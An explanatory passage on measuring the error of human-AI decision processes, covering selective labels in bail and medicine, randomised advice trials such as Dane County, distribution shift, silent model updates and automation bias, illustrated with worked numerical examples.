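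The assessor can avoid both errors by choosing a follow-up period in advance and counting only cases that have completed it. The assessor should also follow assisted and unassisted cases for the same length of time. If a court compares its first months of using an AI with the years before, there has been less time for bad outcomes to appear in the newer cases, which makes the AI look helpful.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

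Judges in the same court often differ in how many defendants they release, and more outcomes are visible in a lenient judge's cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes research on bail that uses these differences to compare an algorithm with human decisions. Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced this method, called contraction, in 2017. Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges in a larger study of bail in 2018.

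In a made-up example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each decide 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 135 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 84 fail to appear. The assessor uses the algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, then removes the 200 riskiest. If 70 of those 200 failed to appear, 65 failures remain among the other 700. The assessor can then compare the algorithm with the strict judge at the same release rate, 65 failures against 84, using only observed outcomes.

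The comparison requires both judges to receive similar cases. That is plausible where cases are assigned by rota, but not where difficult cases go to an experienced judge. The judge must also affect the outcome only through the decision. If the lenient judge explains court dates more clearly, for example, some of her defendants will appear because of the explanation.

The 100 people whom the lenient judge detained stay detained in the calculation, so the 65 failures result from a mixed rule in which the judge detains 100 people and the algorithm detains 200. To credit the result to the algorithm alone, the assessor also has to assume that it would have detained much the same 100. The method cannot evaluate a rule that releases more people than the most lenient judge does. Within these limits, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* reports that algorithms outperformed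 some judges at reducing reoffending.

### Filling in the missing outcomes or bounding them

An assessor could also fill in each missing outcome with a guess. Some researchers have based the guess on agreement between decision-makers. If several judges would consistently detain a certain kind of defendant, the researchers assume that such a defendant would have failed to appear. This is reasonable when the judges predict behaviour well, but they may all share the same mistaken belief. They may also detain someone for a reason unrelated to the prediction. For example, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* mentions that some defendants may be ineligible for bail.

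A more common assumption is that defendants who look alike in the record carry the same risk whether or not the judge released them. Statisticians call this "missing at random". In the earlier example with 300 detained defendants, a model fitted to the released defendants might predict that 120 of the 300 would have failed to appear. The judges would then have detained 180 people needlessly, and the joint error would be 28.5%.

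Judges see things that the record leaves out. If a defendant's behaviour in court gave the judge a good reason to detain him, a released person with the same age and criminal history is a poor guide to what he would have done if released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) concludes that every method of filling in these missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

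The alternative is to report a range. If all 300 detained defendants would have failed to appear, the judges' only mistakes were the 105 bad releases, and the joint error is 10.5%. If all 300 would have come to court, the detentions were mistakes too, and the joint error is 40.5%. The range is 30 percentage points wide because the judges detained 30% of defendants, and more cases would not narrow it. If the assessor assumes that detained defendants were at least as risky as released ones, at least 45 of the 300 would have failed to appear, which lowers the top of the range to 36%.

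A wide range can still be enough to answer a practical question. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study algorithms that make decisions about two groups of people. They measure accuracy by the rate of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the two groups' decision rates are. In some cases they can prove that another algorithm would be more accurate for both groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. An institution could use such a proof to justify replacing its algorithm without knowing either algorithm's error rate. Liu, Molinari and Velez need the missing-at-random assumption to calculate the error rates themselves.

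### Asking experts what would have happened

Medical experts can sometimes make an informed guess about an outcome that treatment decisions have hidden. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used such guesses for 1,429 of 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. Nobody could observe whether these 1,429 would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support or another fatal event, such as organ failure, had occurred. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive.

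If an assessor counted these patients as having had no chance of recovery, a wrong prediction could become impossible to detect. If an AI predicted a poor outcome, the doctors withdrew treatment and the patient died, the assessor would mark both the prediction and the decision as correct, even if the patient could have recovered. Leaving these patients out is not much better, because 68% of the 1,068 patients with usable outcomes recovered, while the experts gave most of the others a much lower chance of recovery.

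Shen and colleagues trained several models and compared them separately on patients with known outcomes and patients with unknown outcomes. A standard model, trained only on known outcomes, and a model trained to match the experts closely ranked the patients with known outcomes equally well. Given one patient who recovered and one who did not, each model assigned the first a higher chance of recovery about 88% of the time. For the patients with unknown outcomes, though, the standard model's predictions differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points, compared with 5 for the other model. An assessor who measured only how well the models ranked the known cases would have missed this difference.

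The model closer to the experts was not necessarily better, because it also gave patients who had recovered much too low a chance of recovery. Its average squared error on the known cases was 0.407, compared with 0.116 for the standard model and 0.25 for always predicting a 50% chance. A version that followed the experts less closely fell between the two models on both measures.

Nobody can check the experts' guesses against what would have happened if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues warn that pessimism about recovery can be self-fulfilling, and experts trained in the same practice may share the pessimism of the doctors who stopped treatment. Disagreement between experts gives some idea of the uncertainty, but they could all agree and still be wrong. The study also evaluates models alone, so applying its approach to a joint human–AI process would require the doctors' own judgements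 and final decisions.

### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

Comparing outcomes after different predictions does not show whether the predictions affected them. If an alarm predicts illness well, for example, patients with an alarm will fall ill more often than patients without one, even if the alarm has no effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl therefore propose an intervention test, in which the tester assigns predictions at random and then compares the outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would explain must come from the predictions.

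They also estimate how many cases each group needs. If the event happens at rate p₀ after one prediction and p₁ after the other, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false positive, the number is

N = 3.84 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

This gives 144 cases per group for rates of 30% and 20%, and almost 4,000 for rates of 30% and 28%. At these sizes, the expected result only just reaches the threshold for significance, so the test will miss a real effect about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the tester needs roughly twice as many cases.

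Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's section. The effect in the men's section was so small that the test detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000 recommendations.

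Random predictions do little harm on a shopping page, but a hospital could not responsibly give doctors made-up alarms. It might be able to calculate real alarms for all patients and show doctors those for a random half of patients. If patients with hidden alarms fall ill more often than patients whose alarms doctors see, the alarms are changing outcomes. The hidden half also better shows how many alarms are correct, although doctors will treat some of those patients anyway.

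The test can miss effects that cancel out. If seeing a prediction helps one kind of patient and harms another equally, the overall rates will be the same. Late outcomes are also a problem, because the tester must either wait for all of them or use only those that have arrived. Gower-Winter and Krempl leave that problem to future work.

### Measuring the difference when neither error is known

An assessor can measure how much advice changes the error rate, with only the usual sampling error, even if the error rates with and without advice are unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove this for the randomised design mentioned in the previous section, in which a judge sees the AI's advice in only some cases.

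In their setting, a judge either releases an arrested person without payment or imposes cash bail. They define a correct decision by what the person would do if released without payment. This gives four kinds of case:

| If released without payment, the person would | Judge releases | Judge imposes cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| stay out of trouble | a: correct, visible | b: unnecessary bail, hidden |
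| commit a new crime | c: mistaken release, visible | d: correct, hidden |

Let a, b, c and d stand for shares of all cases, and let w say how bad an unnecessary bail decision is compared with a mistaken release. The error is then

error = c + w × b

The assessor can count c but not b. However, a + b is the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Because chance decides which cases come with advice, this total is the same on average in both arms of the trial:

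a(with) + b(with) = a(without) + b(without)

The hidden shares can differ between the arms, but any difference has to match an opposite difference in the visible ones:

b(with) − b(without) = a(without) − a(with)

In other words, if advice leads the judge to release 25 more harmless people, it must also lead to 25 fewer unnecessary bail decisions. Putting this into the formula for the error gives

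error(with) − error(without) = [c(with) − c(without)] + w × [a(without) − a(with)]

Everything on the right is visible. (The published article prints the step for the hidden shares with one side's sign reversed, but the theorem that follows from it is correct.)

Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases in each arm:

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 600 | 625 |
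| Released, new crime | 150 | 155 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 220 |

For every 1,000 people, advice leads to 5 more mistaken releases and 25 fewer unnecessary bail decisions. If both mistakes count equally, there are 20 fewer errors, so the error rate falls by 2 percentage points. It falls from 25% to 23% if 700 of the 1,000 people would stay out of trouble, and from 35% to 33% if 800 would. The assessor can't tell which of the two numbers is right but knows the improvement is 2 points either way.

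The proof assumes that the advice affects behaviour only through the judge's decision. If the judge tells people their risk score and this changes what they do after release, the shares who would stay out of trouble may differ between the arms. If they do, the hidden cases no longer cancel. The proof also assumes that advice in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in other cases. The researchers consider this more plausible for first arrests, so they analysed only those.

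The same reasoning applies to medical treatment if the correct decision depends on what would happen to the patient without treatment. It therefore covers outcomes that a decision changes as well as those it hides. It does not correct errors from proxies, so a court that uses new arrests to measure new crimes will still misjudge both arms.

Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of a correct decision also has a weakness, because it depends only on what a person would do if released without payment. If someone would commit a crime under either decision, imposing cash bail counts as correct even though it would not prevent the crime. To judge whether bail was worthwhile, an assessor would need to know what each person would do under both decisions, which requires stronger assumptions.

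### The Dane County bail trial

Ben-Michael and his co-authors applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The AI was the Public Safety Assessment, a simple scoring system based on a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history. It rates the risks that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and a fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge received the assessment in about half of the cases, chosen at random.

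The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests, with these decisions, as the preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues reports them:

| | Without advice (943 cases) | With advice (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and score both favour release | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Judge and score both favour cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Judge releases, score favours cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
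| Judge imposes cash bail, score favours release | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

Without advice, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases, but these were not really overrides because the judge had not seen the recommendation. With advice, the decision differed in 24.5% of cases. Agreement was therefore 5.6 percentage points higher with advice (standard error 2.0), so the judge seems to have taken some notice of the score.

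Ben-Michael and colleagues found that advice made no significant difference to overall error, mistaken releases or unnecessary bail, either for everyone together or for any of the groups they examined by race and sex. The judge released about three-quarters of the people in each arm, 705 in both cases. Because the release rate barely changed, advice could have noticeably reduced overall error only if fewer of the released people had committed new crimes.

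This is weaker than showing that the advice made no difference. If a quarter of released people committed a new crime, the 95% interval calculated from simple counts would extend about 7 percentage points either side of the estimate. The researchers adjusted for differences between cases, which should narrow the interval somewhat, but they probably still could not have detected a change of a few points in either direction. The data cover only about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method. The final analysis is still to come.

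### What the trial can show about the AI alone

No arm of the trial used the score alone to make decisions. The researchers know what the score recommended in every case, but when it recommended release and the judge imposed cash bail, they cannot tell which was right. They can therefore give only a range for the difference between the score's error and the judge's.

When the score and the judge agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect the difference between their error rates. In 195 of the 943 cases without advice, the judge released someone against the score's recommendation, and the outcomes are visible. Suppose, for illustration, that 140 of these people stayed out of trouble and 55 did not. The score would then have made 85 more mistakes than the judge in these cases. The outcomes of the other 89 disagreements are hidden. If all 89 people would have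 stayed out of trouble, the score made 4 fewer mistakes than the judge overall, and if none would have, it made 174 more. The score's error rate minus the judge's is therefore between −0.4 and +18.5 percentage points.

This range is 18.9 points wide, twice the share of hidden disagreements. Data from the other arm can narrow it, because the score's recommendations and people's behaviour do not depend on whether the judge saw the advice. Hidden disagreements made up 7.4% of cases in that arm, so combining the arms narrows the range to 14.8 points or less, though sampling error widens it again.

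Unnecessary bail is easier to compare. In the illustration, the score would have imposed unnecessary bail on 140 people whom the judge released, while the judge imposed it on at most 89 people whom the score would have released. The score therefore does worse on unnecessary bail whatever the hidden outcomes are. In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that decisions by the score alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions, while the difference in mistaken releases was generally not significant.

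Whether the score is worse overall depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a mistaken release. For new crimes, the data favour the unassisted judge only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. If the two are equally bad, the comparison is inconclusive for arrested people as a whole, so the article's claim that the score is "less accurate" than the judge is slightly too strong. For new violent crimes, which are much rarer, the threshold in the preprint is 0.35. The data did not favour the score at any weighting of unnecessary bail from 0.01 to 100 times as bad as a mistaken release.

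The method can also evaluate an AI that the court never used, as long as that AI can produce a recommendation for each recorded case. The researchers gave Llama 3, an open-source language model, the same facts about each person and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 too would have imposed significantly more unnecessary bail than the judge.

A harsh AI is relatively easy to evaluate in this way, because the judge has released many of the people it would have held and their behaviour is on record. An AI that would release many more people than the judge does is much harder to evaluate. Most of its disagreements with the judge would be about people the judge held, and how they would have behaved if released is unknown. The range for the AI's error could therefore be too wide for a court to decide whether to adopt it.

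## What happens when the cases or the AI system change?

Even an unbiased estimate of the joint error applies only to the cases and the AI version in the record. If a hospital later treats older patients, or the supplier replaces the model, the estimate can be wrong for current decisions.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways the cases can change. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, for instance because a clinic's patients get older, but a patient with given features is as likely to be ill as before. In label shift, the condition becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons, but the features of ill people stay the same. In concept drift, the relationship between features and outcomes changes, for instance because of a new medical guideline. These changes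 often occur together. An ageing population, for example, changes the mix of patients and makes many diseases more common.

### A harder mix of cases

Suppose a clinician and an AI working together err on 5% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones. If 80% of cases are easy, their overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25%, or 9%. If a nearby clinic closes and its hard cases move over, making half of all cases hard, the rate rises to 15%. Neither the clinician nor the AI has become worse, but a manager who sees only the overall rate might retrain staff who don't need it.

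A change in mix can also remove complementarity. In this made-up example, the error rates on easy and hard cases stay the same throughout:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | 80% easy | 50% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 12% | 16% | 12.8% | 14% |
| AI alone | 6% | 36% | 12% | 21% |
| Joint | 5% | 25% | 9% | 15% |

When hard cases become common, the gain from using the AI goes from 3 percentage points to a loss of 1 point, because the clinician does worse on those cases with the AI than without it. While hard cases are rare, this has little effect on overall performance.

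An assessor who knows the new mix can correct the old record by reweighting it. Each old case gets the weight

weight = share of such cases now / share of such cases in the record

Of 2,000 recorded cases, 1,600 are easy and contain 80 errors, and 400 are hard and contain 100 errors. To represent a half-and-half mix, each easy case gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, and each hard case a weight of 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5. The weighted errors total 80 × 0.625 + 100 × 2.5 = 300, which is 15% of 2,000. This estimate doesn't require waiting for new outcomes, but it is less precise because it depends heavily on the 400 hard cases. If the cases are independent, its 95% interval is 12.8% to 17.2%, compared with 7.7% to 10.3% for the original 9% error rate.

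Reweighting cannot help with a kind of case that the record does not contain. It can also mislead if the groups are too broad, for example if the hard cases from the other clinic are harder than the old ones. In a joint process, unlike with an AI on its own, the clinician's error rate may also change with the number of hard cases. The calculation assumes that the clinician still errs on 25% of them, but someone who gets more than twice as many may have less time for each.

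### A rarer condition

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a process flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. Suppose that both are 90%, and that the condition becomes less common:

| Per 1,000 people | 10% are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Ill and missed | 10 | 2 |
| Healthy and flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Healthy and cleared | 810 | 882 |
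| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | 15.5% |

The process is as accurate as before, but five out of six alarms are now false. Based on the old record, a patient with an alarm would have a one in two chance of illness, which is about three times too high. Users who learn that most alarms are false may also start to ignore them, which would lower the pair's sensitivity.

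Accuracy stays at 90% only because sensitivity and specificity are equal here. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, the same fall in prevalence would raise accuracy from 92.5% to 94.5%, while the share of alarms that are correct would drop from 61% to 22%. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would think its process had improved.

The assessor can correct for this change too, by weighting ill and healthy cases in the record to match the new prevalence. The new prevalence may take years to observe directly, but if sensitivity and specificity have not changed, the assessor can work it out from how often the process raises an alarm:

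prevalence = (alarm rate − 1 + specificity) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the alarm rate falls from 18% to 11.6%, which gives an estimated prevalence of (0.116 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 2%. The estimate is sensitive to small errors, since an alarm rate that is one percentage point too high makes the estimated prevalence 1.25 points too high. The method also fails if the remaining patients have milder illness that is easier to miss.

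### When the same features lead to a different outcome

For example, a doctor and an AI might work together to predict which hospital patients will be readmitted within a month. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have advanced heart failure. The pair predicts readmission for all 200 and is right about 150. It predicts no readmission for the other 800 and is right about 760. That makes 90 errors, or 9%. The hospital then introduces a better drug for heart failure, and only 60 of 200 such patients are readmitted. If the pair keeps making the same predictions, it will be wrong about 140 of them instead of 50. With the same 40 errors among the other patients, the joint error will be 18%.

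Reweighting does not change the estimate here. The hospital still has 200 patients with heart failure in every 1,000, so every old case gets a weight of 1 and the estimate stays at 9%. The patients' features are the same as before, but the outcomes recorded for the old cases are out of date. The assessor needs outcomes from after the change, though not necessarily many. Among 50 recent patients with heart failure, about 15 would have returned, compared with the 37 or 38 expected from the old record.

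It is hard to know that such a check is necessary. Reweighting for a new case mix depends on the relationship between features and outcomes staying the same, and Dolin and colleagues point out that this is usually impossible to verify without explicit testing. Even if the AI does not account for the drug, the doctor may know about it and stop following the AI's advice on these patients. The joint error would then rise by less than the AI's error, but an assessor could not determine from the old record how much less.

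### Google's mammography system in London

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a two-phase evaluation of Google's mammography system. The researchers first ran the system on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. Between November 2023 and February 2024, they ran it live on 9,266 new cases at 12 London sites belonging to two of those services. They had used data from 2016 to choose a threshold for each service, the score above which the AI would recall a woman for further tests.

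The AI turned out to recall far more women than the researchers had planned, so after about two weeks they raised the thresholds:

| Recall rate | AI, first threshold | First reader, same period | AI, new threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The new threshold was meant to keep the AI's recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. It just achieved this at one service, but at the other the AI's rate was still more than 5 points above. The target had to be based on recall rates because follow-up outcomes were not yet available. A recall rate can rise because the AI has become too sensitive or because more women had cancer that month, and the rate alone does not show which. The study did find a higher cancer rate in the weeks after the change.

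The AI could still tell cancers from healthy tissue. In both phases, when it compared a breast with a cancer that screening had found to a breast without one, it gave the breast with cancer the higher score about 98% of the time. If all scores rise together, this measure stays the same while many more women cross the threshold. An assessor who monitored only this measure would have missed that the AI was recalling two to three times as many women as the first reader.

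The researchers think that newer scanners, more specific human readers and a different mix of cases contributed. In the older data, the AI had already recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% of those whose images came from an older one. If the London sites had mostly switched to the newer machine, reweighting the older data by scanner might have predicted much of the rise, but the prediction would have been uncertain because only 4,692 images in that data came from the newer machine.

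Radiologists did not act on the AI's output in the live phase, so it did not affect anyone's care. The study's results for radiologists and the AI working together come from simulations. The researchers replaced the second reader's opinion on past mammograms with the AI's, and calculated that reading time would fall by 32% and that the programme would find 17.7% more cancers where every recall goes to arbitration, a further review of the images. They also calculated that arbitration would take 60% more reads. With the recall rates of the first weeks in London, that increase would probably have been much larger. Because the simulations used the old cases, the study did not measure how well radiologists and the AI would have done together after the shift.

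When the researchers raised the threshold, they also changed the AI system. This did little harm to their record, because they could still calculate from the stored scores who would have been recalled in later weeks under the first threshold. But if radiologists had been responding to the AI, the researchers could not have calculated from the scores what the radiologists would have decided under the other threshold.

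### How a more accurate AI can make the pair worse

People who use an AI for a while learn where it tends to be right, but an update can make this knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) and give an example in a shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). A doctor uses an AI that predicts readmissions with 95% accuracy, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients.

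In a hypothetical example, the old version of the AI is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients, all of them younger. The doctor checks its answers on younger patients and corrects 40 of the mistakes, so 10 remain. The new version is wrong about 20 of the 1,000 patients, all elderly, but the doctor accepts its answers on elderly patients without checking, so all 20 mistakes remain. The AI's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, but the joint error rate doubles from 1% to 2%.

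Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's expectations if the new version is right on every case where the user trusts the AI and the old version was right. Developers rarely know what each user trusts, so the researchers also propose a score that does not depend on the user:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

In the example this is 930 / 950, or 98%, which is high even though the update doubled the joint error. The score counts all new mistakes equally, but the damage depends on whether they occur in cases that people have stopped checking.

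To test the idea, the researchers hired online workers to play a game in which they sorted boxes into defective and not defective, with recommendations from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also ask for the true answer, which earned nothing. Accepting every recommendation would earn nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning where the AI failed, for example on blue squares. After 75 of 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85% for some workers. They earned more than workers whose AI stayed at 80% if the updated AI's mistakes were a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares, but less if it made mistakes on new kinds of box.

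The result is good evidence that a better AI can hurt a team's performance, but weaker evidence of how often this happens. The workers could learn nothing about the boxes, whereas a doctor may notice that a prediction looks wrong for her patient. Misplaced trust also carried a heavy penalty in the game.

Ordinary training does seem to produce many new mistakes. Bansal and his co-authors trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version always performed better overall, but its compatibility score was only between 40% and 76%. Most real updates probably involve a smaller jump in data. The researchers could raise the score by adding a penalty to the training procedure:

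new loss = usual loss + weight × loss on cases that the old version got right

A larger weight makes the new version more compatible but eventually less accurate. In tests, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but further gains reduced accuracy much more.

### Do people notice an update?

A later experiment found that users may not notice even a large improvement. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (*What Lies Beneath?*, 2025) asked 252 people to search for more photographs of soldiers and other people from the American Civil War. Without telling participants, the researchers switched at random between search results from a 2017 face-recognition model and results from a much better 2021 model. After each search, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search. They were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as they would have been by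 guessing.

In a separate benchmark, the old model found 54% of the true matches and the new one 76%. Participants picked out 56% of the matches in the old model's results and 63% of those in the new model's. Their precision, the share of chosen photographs that were right, barely changed. Mohanty and colleagues counted only the matches that the model showed participants, and on that basis they describe the improvement in team performance as minimal. If the benchmark rates also held in the experiment, participants found roughly 30% of all true matches with the old model (0.54 × 0.56) and 48% with the new one (0.76 × 0.63), a substantial gain.

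The experiment does not contradict the box game. Participants did eight searches each, with models that switched at random, so they had little chance to learn one model's weaknesses and then make mistakes when the model changed. The experiment does suggest that an organisation should not rely on its staff to report that something has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update had made it worse.

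### Hosted models that change during use

If a language model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can change it without the organisation that uses it installing anything. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine providers disclose. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list of which version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the system in the published evaluations. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence.

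An AI system can change even when it keeps the same dated version of a model, because a provider can change the hidden instructions, the safety filter or the documents that the model searches. The same model can also behave differently on different services. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own service does not apply.

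An AI system's behaviour can change greatly within months. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Programmers working with GPT-4 may not have done as badly, since a person can often repair code that does not run. More recently, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of ChatGPT-5 on long conversations with vulnerable users. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. Different teams ran the two tests, which could explain some of the difference, but ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times.

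Neither example measures decisions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) comes closer because it studies language models that grade essays. It compared successive versions of several models on a standard measure of agreement between graders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement changed in four of five comparisons, twice for the better and twice for the worse. One update to Anthropic's Sonnet model raised agreement by 0.03 to 0.06, and the next lowered it by 0.09 to 0.13. A school that expected the second update to help because the first had would have been wrong.

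If a provider changes a model halfway through a record and nobody notes the date, the record mixes two processes. If the joint error rate was 6% on 1,000 cases before the change and 14% on 1,000 cases after it, the rate for the whole record is 10%, which is not the error rate of either process.

### When the old record describes a different process

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence of reliability is valid only while conditions stay "materially unchanged". If a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, they want the organisation to document the change and retest whatever it affects. This is more workable than treating every update as the start of a new process, but it leaves open which changes are material.

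After an AI update, the true outcomes recorded for a joint process are still useful if the cases have not changed, and so are the judgements people made before seeing the AI's output. The assessor can get a new AI-alone error by running the new version on the stored cases. However, the assessor can't recalculate the joint error, because people made their final decisions after seeing the old version's output.

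How much this matters depends largely on how often the new version gives people a different output. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring an update by the share of a fixed set of test cases on which the outcome changes. The new answer may be better, so a change is not necessarily a failure. Suppose 2,000 stored cases include 200 joint errors, or 10%, and the new version gives a different output on 100 cases, 20 of which were errors. If people would respond to unchanged outputs as they did before, the other 1,900 cases still contain 180 errors. On the 100 changed cases, people might now make anywhere from 0 to 100 errors. The joint error rate across all 2,000 cases would therefore be between 9% and 14%. The width of that range, 5 percentage points, equals the share of outputs that changed.

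Whether the old record is still good enough depends on how much error the hospital can accept. If it can accept up to 15%, the record still supports using the process. If its limit is 12%, the record no longer shows whether the process meets that limit, and the hospital should treat the updated process as a new one until it has more evidence. It can build on the old record by showing the 100 changed cases to staff who have not seen them and recording what they decide with the new output.

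Comparing answers before and after an update requires a baseline, because some models give different answers to the same question even when the model stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which the same version gave different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of repeats. If 5% of answers differ after an update, the assessor first has to find out how many would have differed without it.

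The range also depends on the assumption that people respond to the same output in the same way. This is most plausible just after an update, before they have learned how the new version behaves. It fails immediately if the update changes the explanations, the order of the steps or anything else that users see. When the output is free text, two versions can both recommend surgery, but one may give far more persuasive reasons. *RADE* warns that its measure would count such a case as unchanged. For a free-text system, the hospital would have to measure the joint error again on new cases.

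## How does performance change as people keep using the AI?

Even if the cases and the AI stay the same, joint performance can change because people change how they use the AI. A radiologist who has read a thousand examinations with the AI may trust it more than in her first week, or may have stopped looking at its warnings.

### How users change

As people come to trust a system, they may become more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard information that contradicts it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system look credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion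 was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

The experiment shows that even experts will often follow wrong suggestions after a short run of correct ones. It doesn't show deference growing, because every reader saw the same ten correct suggestions first. The drop in a clinic could be quite different, because real products are wrong much less often than the AI in the experiment and no patient depended on the readers' answers.

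People can also defer to an AI when it flags nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten NHS readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

Alert fatigue is the opposite change, in which people stop responding to warnings because there are too many or because most are false. Sánchez cites an independent check of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had installed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The check found that only 12% of its alerts were correct. If a doctor gets 100 such alerts and ignores half of them at random, she will miss about six of the 12 patients who need help.

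A doctor who learns when the AI errs can ignore just as many alerts and do less harm. If she notices that alerts soon after surgery are almost always false, and ignores those, she may miss one patient or none. But people can learn this only if they find out whether the AI was right. Workers in the box-sorting game from the previous section could learn from their gains and losses, whereas a radiologist may wait years to hear about a missed cancer.

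People who use an AI may also lose skill at working without it, because they get less practice. This matters when the AI is unavailable, and it can matter when the AI is running too, since a doctor needs her own judgement to notice that the AI is wrong. People may instead gain skill if they learn from the AI. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) cites a study that followed chess players over time and found that whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use AI feedback.

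### Global, immediate, habituation and skilling effects

Several of these changes can happen at once, so it helps to define their combined results separately from their causes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects, each of which compares the same people at the same time under two different histories of AI use. Here is an invented example of doctors' accuracy in month twelve:

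| History of AI use | Accuracy in month twelve |
|---|---|
| Never used the AI | 80% |
| Use it now for the first time | 86% |
| Have used it on every case for a year | 82% |
| Used it on every case until now, when it is switched off | 77% |

The global effect is the difference between using the AI all year and never using it, which is 82 − 80, or +2 percentage points. The immediate effect is what the AI does for someone who has never had it before, 86 − 80, or +6 points. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term and first-time users, both with the AI in front of them, 82 − 86, or −4 points. The global effect is always the sum of the other two, because the accuracy of first-time users cancels out:

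global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

+2 = +6 − 4

The skilling effect is the difference in performance without the AI between people who have just lost it and people who never had it. Here it is 77 − 80, or −3 points, so the doctors have lost some skill. The effect is not another term in the sum, though lost skill may be one reason why long-term users do worse with the AI than first-time users do.

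Suppose the hospital switches off the AI for a day to measure its benefit, and accuracy drops from 82% to 77%. Only 2 of those 5 points are an improvement over never having introduced the AI. The other 3 are skill that the doctors lost while using it, so the hospital would overestimate the benefit if it credited the AI with all 5.

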